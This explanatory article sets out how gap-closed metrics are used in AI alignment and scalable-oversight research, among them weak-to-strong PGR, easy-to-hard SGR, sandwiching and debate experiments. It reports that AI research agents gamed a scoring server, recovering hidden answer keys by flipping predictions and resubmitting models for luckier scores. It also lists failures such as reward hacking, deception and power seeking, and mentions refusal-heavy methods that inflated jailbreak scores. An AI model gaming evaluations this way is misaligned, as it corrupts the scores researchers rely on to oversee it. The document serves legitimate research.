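# Gap-closed metrics in AI alignment when the correct answers are unknown

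## What a gap fraction measures and which correct answers it needs

A gap fraction reports how well a training method works by placing its score between two others. The lower one, the floor, is the score of a baseline, such as a model with no extra training. The upper one, the ceiling, is the score taken as the best result the method could have reached. The gap fraction is the share of the distance between them that the method has covered:

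gap fraction = (method score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the method gained nothing over the floor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use the measure mostly in experiments where a weak AI model supervises a stronger one. Every score in the formula comes from comparing a model's outputs with an answer key, a set of labels for what the outputs should have been. Nobody has a correct answer key for the tasks that alignment researchers worry about most.

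### Why researchers train strong models on weak labels

Developers steer today's language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. The OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the case where they can't. For example, if a model more capable than any person wrote a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

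The target task is the one researchers ultimately care about, but humans cannot reliably judge its outputs. Code is only one example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about safety research itself, such as judging how much an experiment reveals about whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own aims. If researchers test a method directly on such a task, nobody can tell whether it worked. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that, for now, researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans.

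So Burns and colleagues studied a smaller version of the problem, in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the future system. Both models work on a test task that has an answer key and that researchers study in place of the target task. The small model is called the weak supervisor because its labels train the large model, which is called the strong student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the same substitution in work done more than two years later.

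A student trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels might reproduce the mistakes too and end up only as good as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model has already learned a great deal from the text it was first trained on. For example, a model that can write complicated code plausibly has some internal grasp of whether code follows its instructions. The supervisor's labels then only need to indicate which skill to use, and the student may apply that skill correctly even on questions the supervisor got wrong. Getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has is called elicitation.

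### The three steps and the formula

For each test task, Burns and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They fine-tune a small model (that is, train it further on examples of the task) with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then answers a fresh set of questions, and its answers, some of them wrong, become the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and it sees no correct labels in this training.
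3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score serves as the ceiling, and Burns and colleagues describe it as standing for "everything the strong model knows".

They then score all three models on test questions with known answers. The gap fraction that results is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It has the weak supervisor as its floor and the strong model trained on correct labels as its ceiling:

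PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that matched its supervisor's accuracy would have a PGR of 0.

The PGR alone doesn't show how accurate the resulting model is. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) ran these steps on SciQ, a set of school science questions recast so that the model judges whether a proposed answer is right. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the supervisor, the three accuracies were 64.7%, 77.9% and 93.4%, so the PGR was 13.2/28.7, or 46%. With a better supervisor, they were 83.8%, 88.1% and 93.4%, so the PGR was 4.3/9.6, or 45%. The PGRs are almost the same, but the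 first student gained three times as many points as the second and still finished ten points behind it.

The smaller the gap, the more the PGR changes with each point of accuracy. One extra point raises the PGR by about 3.5 percentage points in the first case and by more than 10 in the second, where the gap is less than ten points wide. A difference in PGR between two methods that looks large may therefore come from only a handful of test questions.

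The fraction can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one of the methods that Lang and colleagues tested produced a student that scored 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%, for a PGR of about −11%. Values above 1 are possible because the ceiling is the score of one particular trained model, and another model can beat it. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) filtered weak labels with a small network that estimates which of them are correct, then trained eight students on the labels that passed. Three of the eight scored above the ceiling on general-knowledge questions, one with a PGR of 113.9%. But that student's gap was only 6.5 points, and the significance test found an advantage over correct labels for only one of the eight. A fraction slightly over 1 is usually best read as meaning that the student did about as well as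 the ceiling.

### The floor is a choice

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use a different floor for their fraction, which they call recovery: the strong student's score before any fine-tuning, instead of the weak supervisor's score. This choice can change the result greatly. In their tests, OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 73.8% without fine-tuning, 74.7% after plain training on weak labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Training on weak labels therefore closed 0.9 of the 7.4 points between the first and last scores, a recovery of 12%. If the floor is instead the weak supervisor's score of 43.1%, the same student has a PGR of 31.6/38.1, or 83%.

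Both numbers are correct. The 83% measures how far the student ended up above its supervisor, and the 12% measures how much the weak labels taught it compared with what correct labels would have taught. The student would have had a "PGR" of 81% before seeing any weak labels. Burns and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their own high values. For their largest models, a prompt with five correctly worked examples was competitive with full fine-tuning on many tasks, which suggests that the skill was already fairly easy to elicit. A reported fraction is almost impossible to interpret unless its floor is stated.

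### What the first experiments found

The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with roughly ten million times the computing power of the smallest. The language part covered 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of a text, all converted to two-way choices. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. Burns and colleagues summarise plain training on weak labels as typically recovering about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. (Results were patchier on chess puzzles, and poor on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.)

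They got further with a confidence loss, a change to the training objective that lets the student disagree with its supervisor. In ordinary training, the student is penalised for departing from the weak label. With the confidence loss, the target is a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no. Lang and colleagues give the formula, with a usual weight of one half. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the student's own answer is "no", the target becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45, which leans slightly towards "no". So where the student has a firm view, training no longer pushes it fully towards the supervisor's mistake.

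With this loss, Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% of the gap between the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Plain training had a median PGR of about 25% for that gap, lower than the headline figure of half, so the loss roughly tripled the PGR. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. The BoolQ result of −11% also came from a confidence loss, with GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter model.

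Later work has mostly kept the setup and changed the models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found that students consistently outperformed their supervisors across 21 language datasets. Of the several training changes it tried, only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic set nine AI agents to work on raising the PGR. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic says its researchers chose the problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

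### Where the correct answers come in

That objective measure requires someone to already have the correct answers. Burns and colleagues use correct labels to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, and to score both of them and the model trained by the method under test. The method itself may not use correct labels, because it would then be useless on tasks that have none.

Correct answers meant only for scoring a method can easily end up shaping it by accident. Students sometimes get worse late in training as they begin to copy their supervisor's errors, so stopping early can help. When Burns and colleagues used the correct test answers to pick the best stopping point on the language tasks, the PGR was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. They label this "cheating" and don't count it as a valid method. They also acknowledge checking results against correct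 labels many times while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout the project.

Wen and colleagues removed every label from the agents' working environment. The agents could only send predictions to a server and get a PGR back, but some still recovered answers. On a question with two possible answers, an agent can switch its prediction and leave the rest alone. If the PGR goes up, the new answer is correct. This works because the PGR is computed from the answer key, so anyone who can query it often enough can recover the key.

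In a footnote to their third step, Burns and colleagues say that there will be no correct labels for the target tasks, which superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. They allow the use of correct labels today "for scientific and evaluation purposes".

### A missing ceiling and a missing answer key

Not knowing the ceiling is a smaller problem than not having an answer key. The two are easily confused, and people sometimes describe the difficulty as the first.

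Suppose first that only the ceiling is missing, which can happen when there are enough correct answers to test a model but too few to train one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues mention AIME, an American school mathematics competition, as a task with little labelled training data, although anyone can check a model's answers against the published solutions. Lang and colleagues, by contrast, took as many as 20,000 labelled examples from each of their datasets. In the worked example above, a researcher without a ceiling would still know that the student scored 75, 15 points more than the supervisor's 60, but not how much more it could have gained. The gap fraction would be 0.75 with a ceiling of 80 and 0.43 with a ceiling of 95.

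A team that only wants to pick the better of two methods doesn't need to know the ceiling. If both methods have the same floor and ceiling, the one with the higher score also has the higher gap fraction, whatever the ceiling is.

Without an answer key, people can still label the examples as best they can, and a strong model can still train on those labels. But nobody can score the resulting student or the human supervisors, whose score is the floor, so nobody can tell which of two methods did better. The ceiling can't be measured either, because there are no correct labels for training or testing that model.

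| What the researcher has | Floor | Method score | Ceiling | What the researcher can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key and ceiling | known | known | known | the gap fraction |
| Answer key only | known | known | unknown | the gain over the floor in points, and which method is better |
| Neither | unknown | unknown | unknown | no score at all |

All the fractions quoted so far belong in the top row, and the target task belongs in the bottom row. The table has no row for a ceiling without an answer key because a ceiling is a score, and getting a score requires someone to mark the answers.

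## Choosing a trained model or a perfect score as the ceiling

Even with a correct answer key, a researcher may not know the best score a method could have reached, so they have to choose a stand-in ceiling to compute a gap fraction. The usual choices are a perfect score and the score of a model trained on correct labels, which Burns and colleagues used. Some researchers use the score of human experts, which brings other problems. The choice of ceiling can change the reported fraction severalfold, even though the method's own score stays the same.

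### How a wrong ceiling changes the fraction

A stand-in ceiling affects only the denominator of the gap fraction, so swapping the denominators turns the reported fraction into the true one:

true fraction = reported fraction × (stand-in ceiling − floor) / (true ceiling − floor)

The earlier example had a floor of 60, a student at 75 and a stand-in ceiling of 80. If the true ceiling is 95, the correction factor is 20/35, which lowers the reported 0.75 to 0.43. The drop is this large because the assumed gap was only 20 points. With a floor of 20, the same mistake about the ceiling would give a factor of 60/75, and a reported 0.75 would fall only to 0.60.

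No true ceiling can be higher than a perfect score. If the researcher uses 100 as the ceiling, the fraction is 15/40 = 0.375, and the true fraction can't be lower than that. So a perfect score gives a lower bound without any knowledge of the true ceiling. This assumes that the scores themselves are right and that the method beat the floor. (If it didn't, the fraction is negative, and a higher ceiling moves it closer to 0.)

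Any score the same model has reached gives an upper bound on the fraction. If some version of the student has scored 80, the best reachable score is at least 80, so the true fraction is at most 0.75. In the researcher's example, the fraction therefore lies between 0.375 and 0.75. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on a guess about the ceiling.

A wrong ceiling can change which method ranks higher when researchers average over several tasks, though not on a single task. Suppose the floor is 60 on two tasks, and a model trained on correct labels scores 70 on the first and 90 on the second. Method A gains 8 points on the first task and 6 on the second, so it closes 0.8 and 0.2 of the gaps, an average of 0.5. Method B gains 3 and 15 points, which gives 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.4. A therefore ranks higher. If the ceiling is instead a perfect score of 100 on both tasks, A averages 0.175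 and B averages 0.225, so B ranks higher. The ranking changes because the average weights each task's gain by one over the gap between its floor and ceiling, and changing the ceilings changes those weights.

### Easy training questions and the supervision gap recovered

The main attraction of using a model trained on correct labels as the ceiling is that its score can be measured. But that score comes from one training run, and it depends on how many labelled examples the researchers had, how they trained the model and when they stopped. Any of these can make the model score lower than it could.

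The number of examples was a real constraint for Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They studied a different kind of limited supervision from Burns and colleagues. Their models received correct labels, but only for easy questions, and then had to answer hard ones. The idea is that people can often label easy questions reliably even where they struggle with hard ones. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

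SGR = (trained on easy data − unsupervised) / (trained on hard data − unsupervised)

All three scores are accuracies on the hard test questions. The floor is the same model's accuracy with no training examples, much like the floor Uzunoğlu and colleagues use. Hase and colleagues chose it because their strong models, even without supervision, greatly outperformed trained weaker models.

Their main model was Llama-2-70b, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The four question sets covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and school math word problems. They sorted questions into easy and hard by several human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. In the main experiments, "training" meant only placing eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. The SGR was between 70% and 100% on all the measures. Models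 with 7 to 70 billion parameters did about as well on college questions when given high-school examples as when given college examples.

The SGR fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On the same college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The floor and ceiling were the same in both cases, so the third-grade examples produced about three quarters of the gain that the eighth-grade ones did. This comparison is fair because both sets came from the school science data. The drop from near 100% with high-school questions to 74% with eighth-grade ones is harder to interpret because the source of the questions also changed.

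An SGR of 100% means that easy examples helped the model as much as an equal number of hard ones, but the model may still have had a lot of room to improve. Hase and colleagues used only 160 examples to train the model's weights or a small classifier on top of the model, because only 603 college questions were available and they needed most of them for testing. With thousands of labelled hard questions, the ceiling would probably have been higher. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data.

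### When the ceiling model learns from bad labels

People make more mistakes when they label hard questions. Hase and colleagues tested the effect by corrupting training labels, always giving the hard data twice the error rate of the easy data. On the high-school and college questions, once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the model trained on easy data did better on hard questions than the model trained on hard data. They consider such error rates plausible, and cite an estimate that experts answer at most 72% of difficult graduate-level science questions correctly.

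They tested the effect of labeling cost in a similar way. If a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, a fixed budget pays for twice as many easy questions. Under that assumption, easy data was the better use of the budget more often than not.

The first result means that label errors can raise a gap fraction by lowering the ceiling. Suppose an unsupervised model scores 50, a model trained on easy data 60, and a model trained on correctly labelled hard data 62. The SGR is 10/12, or 83%. If errors in the hard labels reduce the last score to 58, the SGR rises to 10/8, or 125%, even though the model trained on easy data hasn't changed. So the harder a task is to label, the lower a trained-model ceiling is likely to be, and the better the method will look against it.

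This problem is worst on the tasks that motivate the research. Hase and colleagues needed questions that humans had already labelled reliably, and they warn that their results may not extend to questions that are almost impossible to label reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones.

### Knowledge that only the weak supervisor has

The ceiling may be too low even when the labels are plentiful and all correct, because the weak supervisor can be right about questions that the strong model gets wrong. A student that learns from those answers can gain skills that the ceiling model lacks.

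Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate this effect from elicitation. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion), and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Averaged over these 180 training runs, the students scored 75.1% before training and 82.5% after. The supervisors scored 79.2%, and the strong models trained on correct labels scored 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or 46%.

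Goel and colleagues then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered correctly. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. It can't have copied those answers from the supervisor, so the researchers count them as elicitation. The student also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The researchers conclude that these correct answers can only come from knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

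That conclusion is probably too strong. Two training runs of the same model rarely miss exactly the same questions, so the student would have got some of these right under almost any training. One could check this by training a second model on correct labels and measuring how often it succeeds where the first one failed. A rate well below 42.2% would make the case for transferred knowledge much stronger.

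A student that could combine everything that either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right would score an estimated 89.2%. Using that score as the ceiling widens the gap from 7.1 points to 10.0 and lowers the same students' PGR from 46% to 33%.

It is unclear whether any training method could reach 89.2%. The student would have to pick the correct answer whenever the two models disagreed. Some of the supervisor's correct answers will also be lucky guesses, which are common on two-way questions. But 89.2% isn't a strict maximum, because a better training run might solve questions that both models miss. I'd treat it as a sign that the usual ceiling is a few points too low rather than as a new ceiling.

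The size of the error should depend on how alike the two models are. If they miss the same questions, combining them adds nothing. Goel and colleagues measured how much the models' mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance, and found that students gained more on tasks with less overlap. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

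### What a fraction above 1 means

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest fractions above 1. It uses mathematics problems, where each weak label is a whole solution and wrong ones can do a lot of harm.

Their method has two stages. First, the weak model answers each question ten times. If enough answers agree, the question goes into the strong model's training set, labeled with the most common answer. This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes difficult questions, because the weak model's answers to them vary. On a five-level scale, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 under the strictest filter. So in the second stage, the newly trained strong model answers each discarded question several times, and the questions it answers consistently go back into the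 training set with those answers. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on the combined set.

With Llama 3 models, the PGR reached 120.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 121.3% on MATH, a harder set. With Deepseek models, it reached 90.0% on GSM8K and 126.8% on MATH. The ceiling in each case was the strong model trained on correct solutions.

The students beat their ceilings by small margins. The accuracies and PGRs that Shi and colleagues report imply a ceiling of about 80.4% for Llama 3 on GSM8K. The student scored 81.5%, a lead of 15 questions out of 1,319. For Deepseek on MATH, the ceiling was 19.6% and the student scored 21.8%, a lead of 11 questions out of 500. Chance alone gives each model's score a standard error of about 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH, about the size of the leads. The reported values are also the highest from several filter settings, which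 favours lucky results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the students came close to their ceilings, but only weak evidence that they beat them.

If a student's lead over the stand-in ceiling is real, the ceiling was too low, because the student has shown that it can reach the higher score. In mathematics, one possible reason is that correct solutions written by people may be harder for a model to learn from than those written by another model. The sensible response is to raise the ceiling to the new score and recompute the other fractions. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, that would lower the PGR of the first stage alone from 99% to 82%.

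A fraction above 1 also doesn't mean the task is nearly solved. The Deepseek student with a PGR of 127% still got almost four out of five questions wrong. Measured against a perfect score, it closed 10.4 of 88.6 points, or 12% of the gap. The 12% is a valid lower bound but probably a very loose one, because nobody had trained this model to anywhere near 100%.

### A perfect score as the ceiling

A perfect score requires no extra training run and no correct training labels, and it is the same for everyone who uses the test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used it as the ceiling when measuring how far AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods and building on each other's results.

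They compute a gap fraction for each benchmark, with the untrained model's measured score as the floor and 1, the highest score the benchmark allows, as the ceiling. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | states something it has shown it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
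| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
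| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

Each percentage is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of the n fractions. This pulls the result towards the weakest benchmark, and a method that gains nothing on one benchmark gets a combined score of zero. For sycophancy, the winning method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its combined figure was 26%, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third.

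With a geometric mean, the ranking of methods doesn't depend on the ceilings, as long as each method improves on every benchmark. Correcting a benchmark's ceiling multiplies every method's fraction on that benchmark by the same factor, so it also multiplies all their combined scores by a common factor. The reversal between methods A and B above couldn't happen. The geometric mean also preserves the lower bound, because if each fraction is at most its true value, so is their geometric mean.

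Chen and colleagues also avoided very small gaps by leaving out any benchmark on which the untrained model already scored above 0.9.

### How to read the 26% and the 96%

The reward hacking and sycophancy results both come from Qwen3.5-2B, but the best score it could reach on each behaviour is unknown. The results therefore don't show that reward hacking is nearly fixed while sycophancy is not. A result of 26% could mean that the agents' methods were poor or that a model this small can't do much better.

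For sycophancy, the first search's result of 26% was probably below the model's limit. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, this time accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently surprising, and reached 34%. Ignoring noise, the first search therefore covered at most about three quarters (26/34) of the distance to the limit. However, the new method did worse than the first one in a separate audit, so its higher benchmark score may not mean that the model became less sycophantic in general.

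For deception, there is weak evidence for the opposite. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in conversation and a judge rates the behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so the winner did no better in the audit than the mid-ranked method. The researchers suggest that the best methods may already be close to the safest behaviour these small models can reach, in which case 82% understates the true fraction. They also give other explanations, such as the benchmarks no longer measuring what the audit measures, and leave the question open.

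A useful model may also be unable to reach a perfect score. A model that refuses every request will never comply with a harmful one. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, against 28.6% for those they accepted. In the most extreme case across these tests, the model still answered only 6% of harmless requests. The relevant ceiling is therefore the best score a model can get while still answering harmless requests, and nobody knows how far below 1 that is.

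With a perfect score as the ceiling, the gap-closed figure is a lower bound only as far as the ceiling is concerned. The method's own score can still be too high. Chen and colleagues point out that each winner is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so its score is biased upwards. The agents also tried to exploit this noise. Of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers confirmed, 26 were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A fresh test of the winning model would remove most of this bias.

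The benchmarks also have to represent the behaviour. When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap there, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two related benchmarks. The main experiments therefore used several benchmarks.

For these reasons, the 96% isn't comparable with the PGR of 0.97 that agents reached in Anthropic's April study of weak supervision, which had a different floor and ceiling.

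### One result with two ceilings

In a last experiment, Chen and colleagues could compare their result with a trained model's measured score as well as a perfect score. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried over 50 sets of training data, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit of all ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, had closed 72%.

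With the released model as the ceiling, the correction gives 0.65/0.72, or 90%. Anthropic's summary uses this second reading, describing the result as nearly matching the production model. Both readings are fair. The 65% figure means that over a third of the measured bad behaviour remained, while the 90% figure means that a procedure needing few resources came close to one needing many on this audit. The comparison favours the agent, which optimised for the audit directly, whereas the released model had been trained for much else. The released model's 72% was the best score anybody had measured, but a higher score is clearly possible.

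### The claim that each ceiling supports

The averages from Goel and colleagues show how much the wording of a result has to change with the ceiling. The supervisors averaged 79.2% and the students 82.5%, so the gain is 3.3 points in every row.

| Ceiling | Ceiling score | Gap fraction | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% | 46% | Weak labels produced almost half of the improvement over the supervisor that correct labels produced |
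| Everything that either this model or the supervisor gets right | 89.2% | 33% | The student got a third of the way to combining what both models know |
| Perfect score | 100% | 16% | The student closed at least 16% of the gap, whatever the true ceiling is |

The first row is the one to use when deciding whether to pay for correct labels, provided that the ceiling model was trained on enough good labels. If the question is how much room a better method might have, the first row makes the current method look too good and the last row probably makes it look too bad. Readers can make either calculation themselves if the researcher publishes the three underlying scores alongside the fraction.

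## Using human experts as the ceiling

When nobody has trained a model on correct labels for a task, researchers can have human experts do the task and use their score against the answer key as the ceiling. This ceiling is easy to explain because most readers have a better idea of how good a doctor is than of how good a fine-tuned model is. But it only works while the experts outperform the models, and on some well-known question sets they no longer do.

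### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the design that most of this work follows. Its starting example is health advice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on far more medical text than the average internet user has read, yet by default it imitated a random person online instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

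She suggested practising on tasks where the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people, hence the name sandwiching. The less capable group supervises the model, using the tools and procedures the researchers want to test. The more capable group provides the standard of comparison. For example, software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and then people who can't code try to train a model to the same level. Similarly, people who know only English or only French, perhaps with a dictionary, try to train a translation model as good as one that bilingual people trained.

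The experts must not help the non-experts supervise the model. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* asked that no data from experts be used in training, and Cotra replied that she should have stressed this as a major goal. Likewise, weak-to-strong methods must not use correct labels.

In Cotra's version, the ceiling is the score of a model that the experts trained. Later experiments have mostly used the experts' own score, which is easier to measure but isn't a true maximum. People can train a model to do better than they do themselves, because they can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Cotra cites a project in which a model trained on human ratings wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than the posts' authors had.

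### The first sandwiching experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first small test of the idea at Anthropic. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems in ways that keep working when the systems outperform their supervisors. The researchers simplified Cotra's design by letting participants only chat with the model, not train it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts. As a result, they did not measure the best performance that experts could have got out of the same model.

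One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions taken largely from high-school, undergraduate and professional practice exams. The other was QuALITY, which asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and another 100 without it.

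| | MMLU, one person | MMLU, vote of four | QuALITY, one person | QuALITY, vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 57.2% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| With the model | 75.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 86.0% |
| Expert ceiling | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Gap fraction | 55% | 50% | 63% | 83% |

The votes, which give more weight to confident participants, are the fairer comparison here because both ceilings are group scores. On QuALITY, using a vote instead of one person raises the fraction of the gap closed from 63% to 83%.

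Bowman and colleagues took both ceilings from earlier work. The 93.5% comes from people who read the stories without a time limit. The 90% for MMLU is only what the test's creators assumed a committee of experts would score. If a real committee scored 85%, the vote would close 12/19 of the gap, or 63%, instead of 50%.

A sandwiching experiment also has two possible floors, the people without the model and the model alone. With its best prompting method, the model alone scored 65.6% on MMLU and 66.9% on QuALITY. From that floor, one person working with the model closed 40% of the gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. The fractions in the table measure how much the model helped the people, while these lower ones measure how much the people improved on the model. The lower fractions matter more for oversight, since a supervisor who can't improve on the model's answers adds nothing.

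The table covers only four of the five people on each task. Without any help, the fifth person on MMLU scored 84% and the fifth on QuALITY scored 89%, both well above the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues left these two out because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model has. That is reasonable, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help. Including the fifth person on MMLU would have raised the single-person floor from 57.2% to about 62.6%.

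The participants were also overconfident. On most questions, the vote of the four people working with the model reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, but those answers were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The gap fraction doesn't reflect this overconfidence, which is a serious weakness for a supervision method because supervisors on a target task would have only their confidence to judge whether an answer is right.

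### Debates about a hidden passage

Researchers can create non-experts, rather than having to find them, by limiting people's time or withholding information. Bowman and colleagues limited participants' time on QuALITY, while experiments on AI debate usually withhold information.

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so the judge can recognise an answer they couldn't have found alone. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters had the whole story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked quotes that matched the text as verified.

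Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story | Gap fraction for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 97% |

For the language-model judge, the gap closed is (75.6 − 48)/(92.5 − 48) = 62%. Khan and colleagues report about 60% and call it the performance gap recovered, but their floor is the judge without the story and their ceiling is the same judge with it.

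The 97% for human judges probably overstates how fully debate replaced reading the story. Khan and colleagues didn't give the story to their human judges, so they took the 89% ceiling from QuALITY. They consider it too low, because they kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. Their judges also chose between two answers, whereas the original questions have four. With a perfect score as the ceiling, the fraction would be 28/40, or 70%, so the true value lies between 70% and 97%. If people with the story did as well as the language model with the story, the fraction would be 28/32.5, or 86%.

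*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with language models as the only judges. Three of the tasks involved an article hidden from the judge. All four judges did best on these tasks when they were allowed to read the article. Three of them did better with debate than with neither debate nor the article, so debate closed part of the gap. Debate did not help the weakest judge, a model with 7 billion parameters.

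The choice of floor matters in these experiments too. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so they also looked at consultants arguing for the answer they would have chosen themselves. On the hidden-article tasks, this consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges who heard only the consultant were more accurate than judges in the matching version of debate. If those judges' accuracy were the floor, debate would have a negative gap fraction. Debate still had an important advantage, because judges were far more likely to notice when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also uses this kind of consultant as a baseline, comparing people who get only its advice with people who get the advice plus further help.

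More recent studies with human judges have moved away from reading comprehension. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, on which many had strong prior beliefs. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped people but not the weaker AI judges. People had also outperformed language-model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. A gap fraction measured with AI judges is therefore a poor guide to what human judges would achieve, and could be too high or too low.

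### Missing facts and missing ability

Hiding a passage from the judge is a good model of a supervisor who lacks facts that the AI has. For example, a manager may not have read a thousand pages of contracts that an AI has read and can quote. Because the floor and ceiling differ only in whether the judge has the text, the gap fraction measures the share of the benefit of reading the text that the debate provided.

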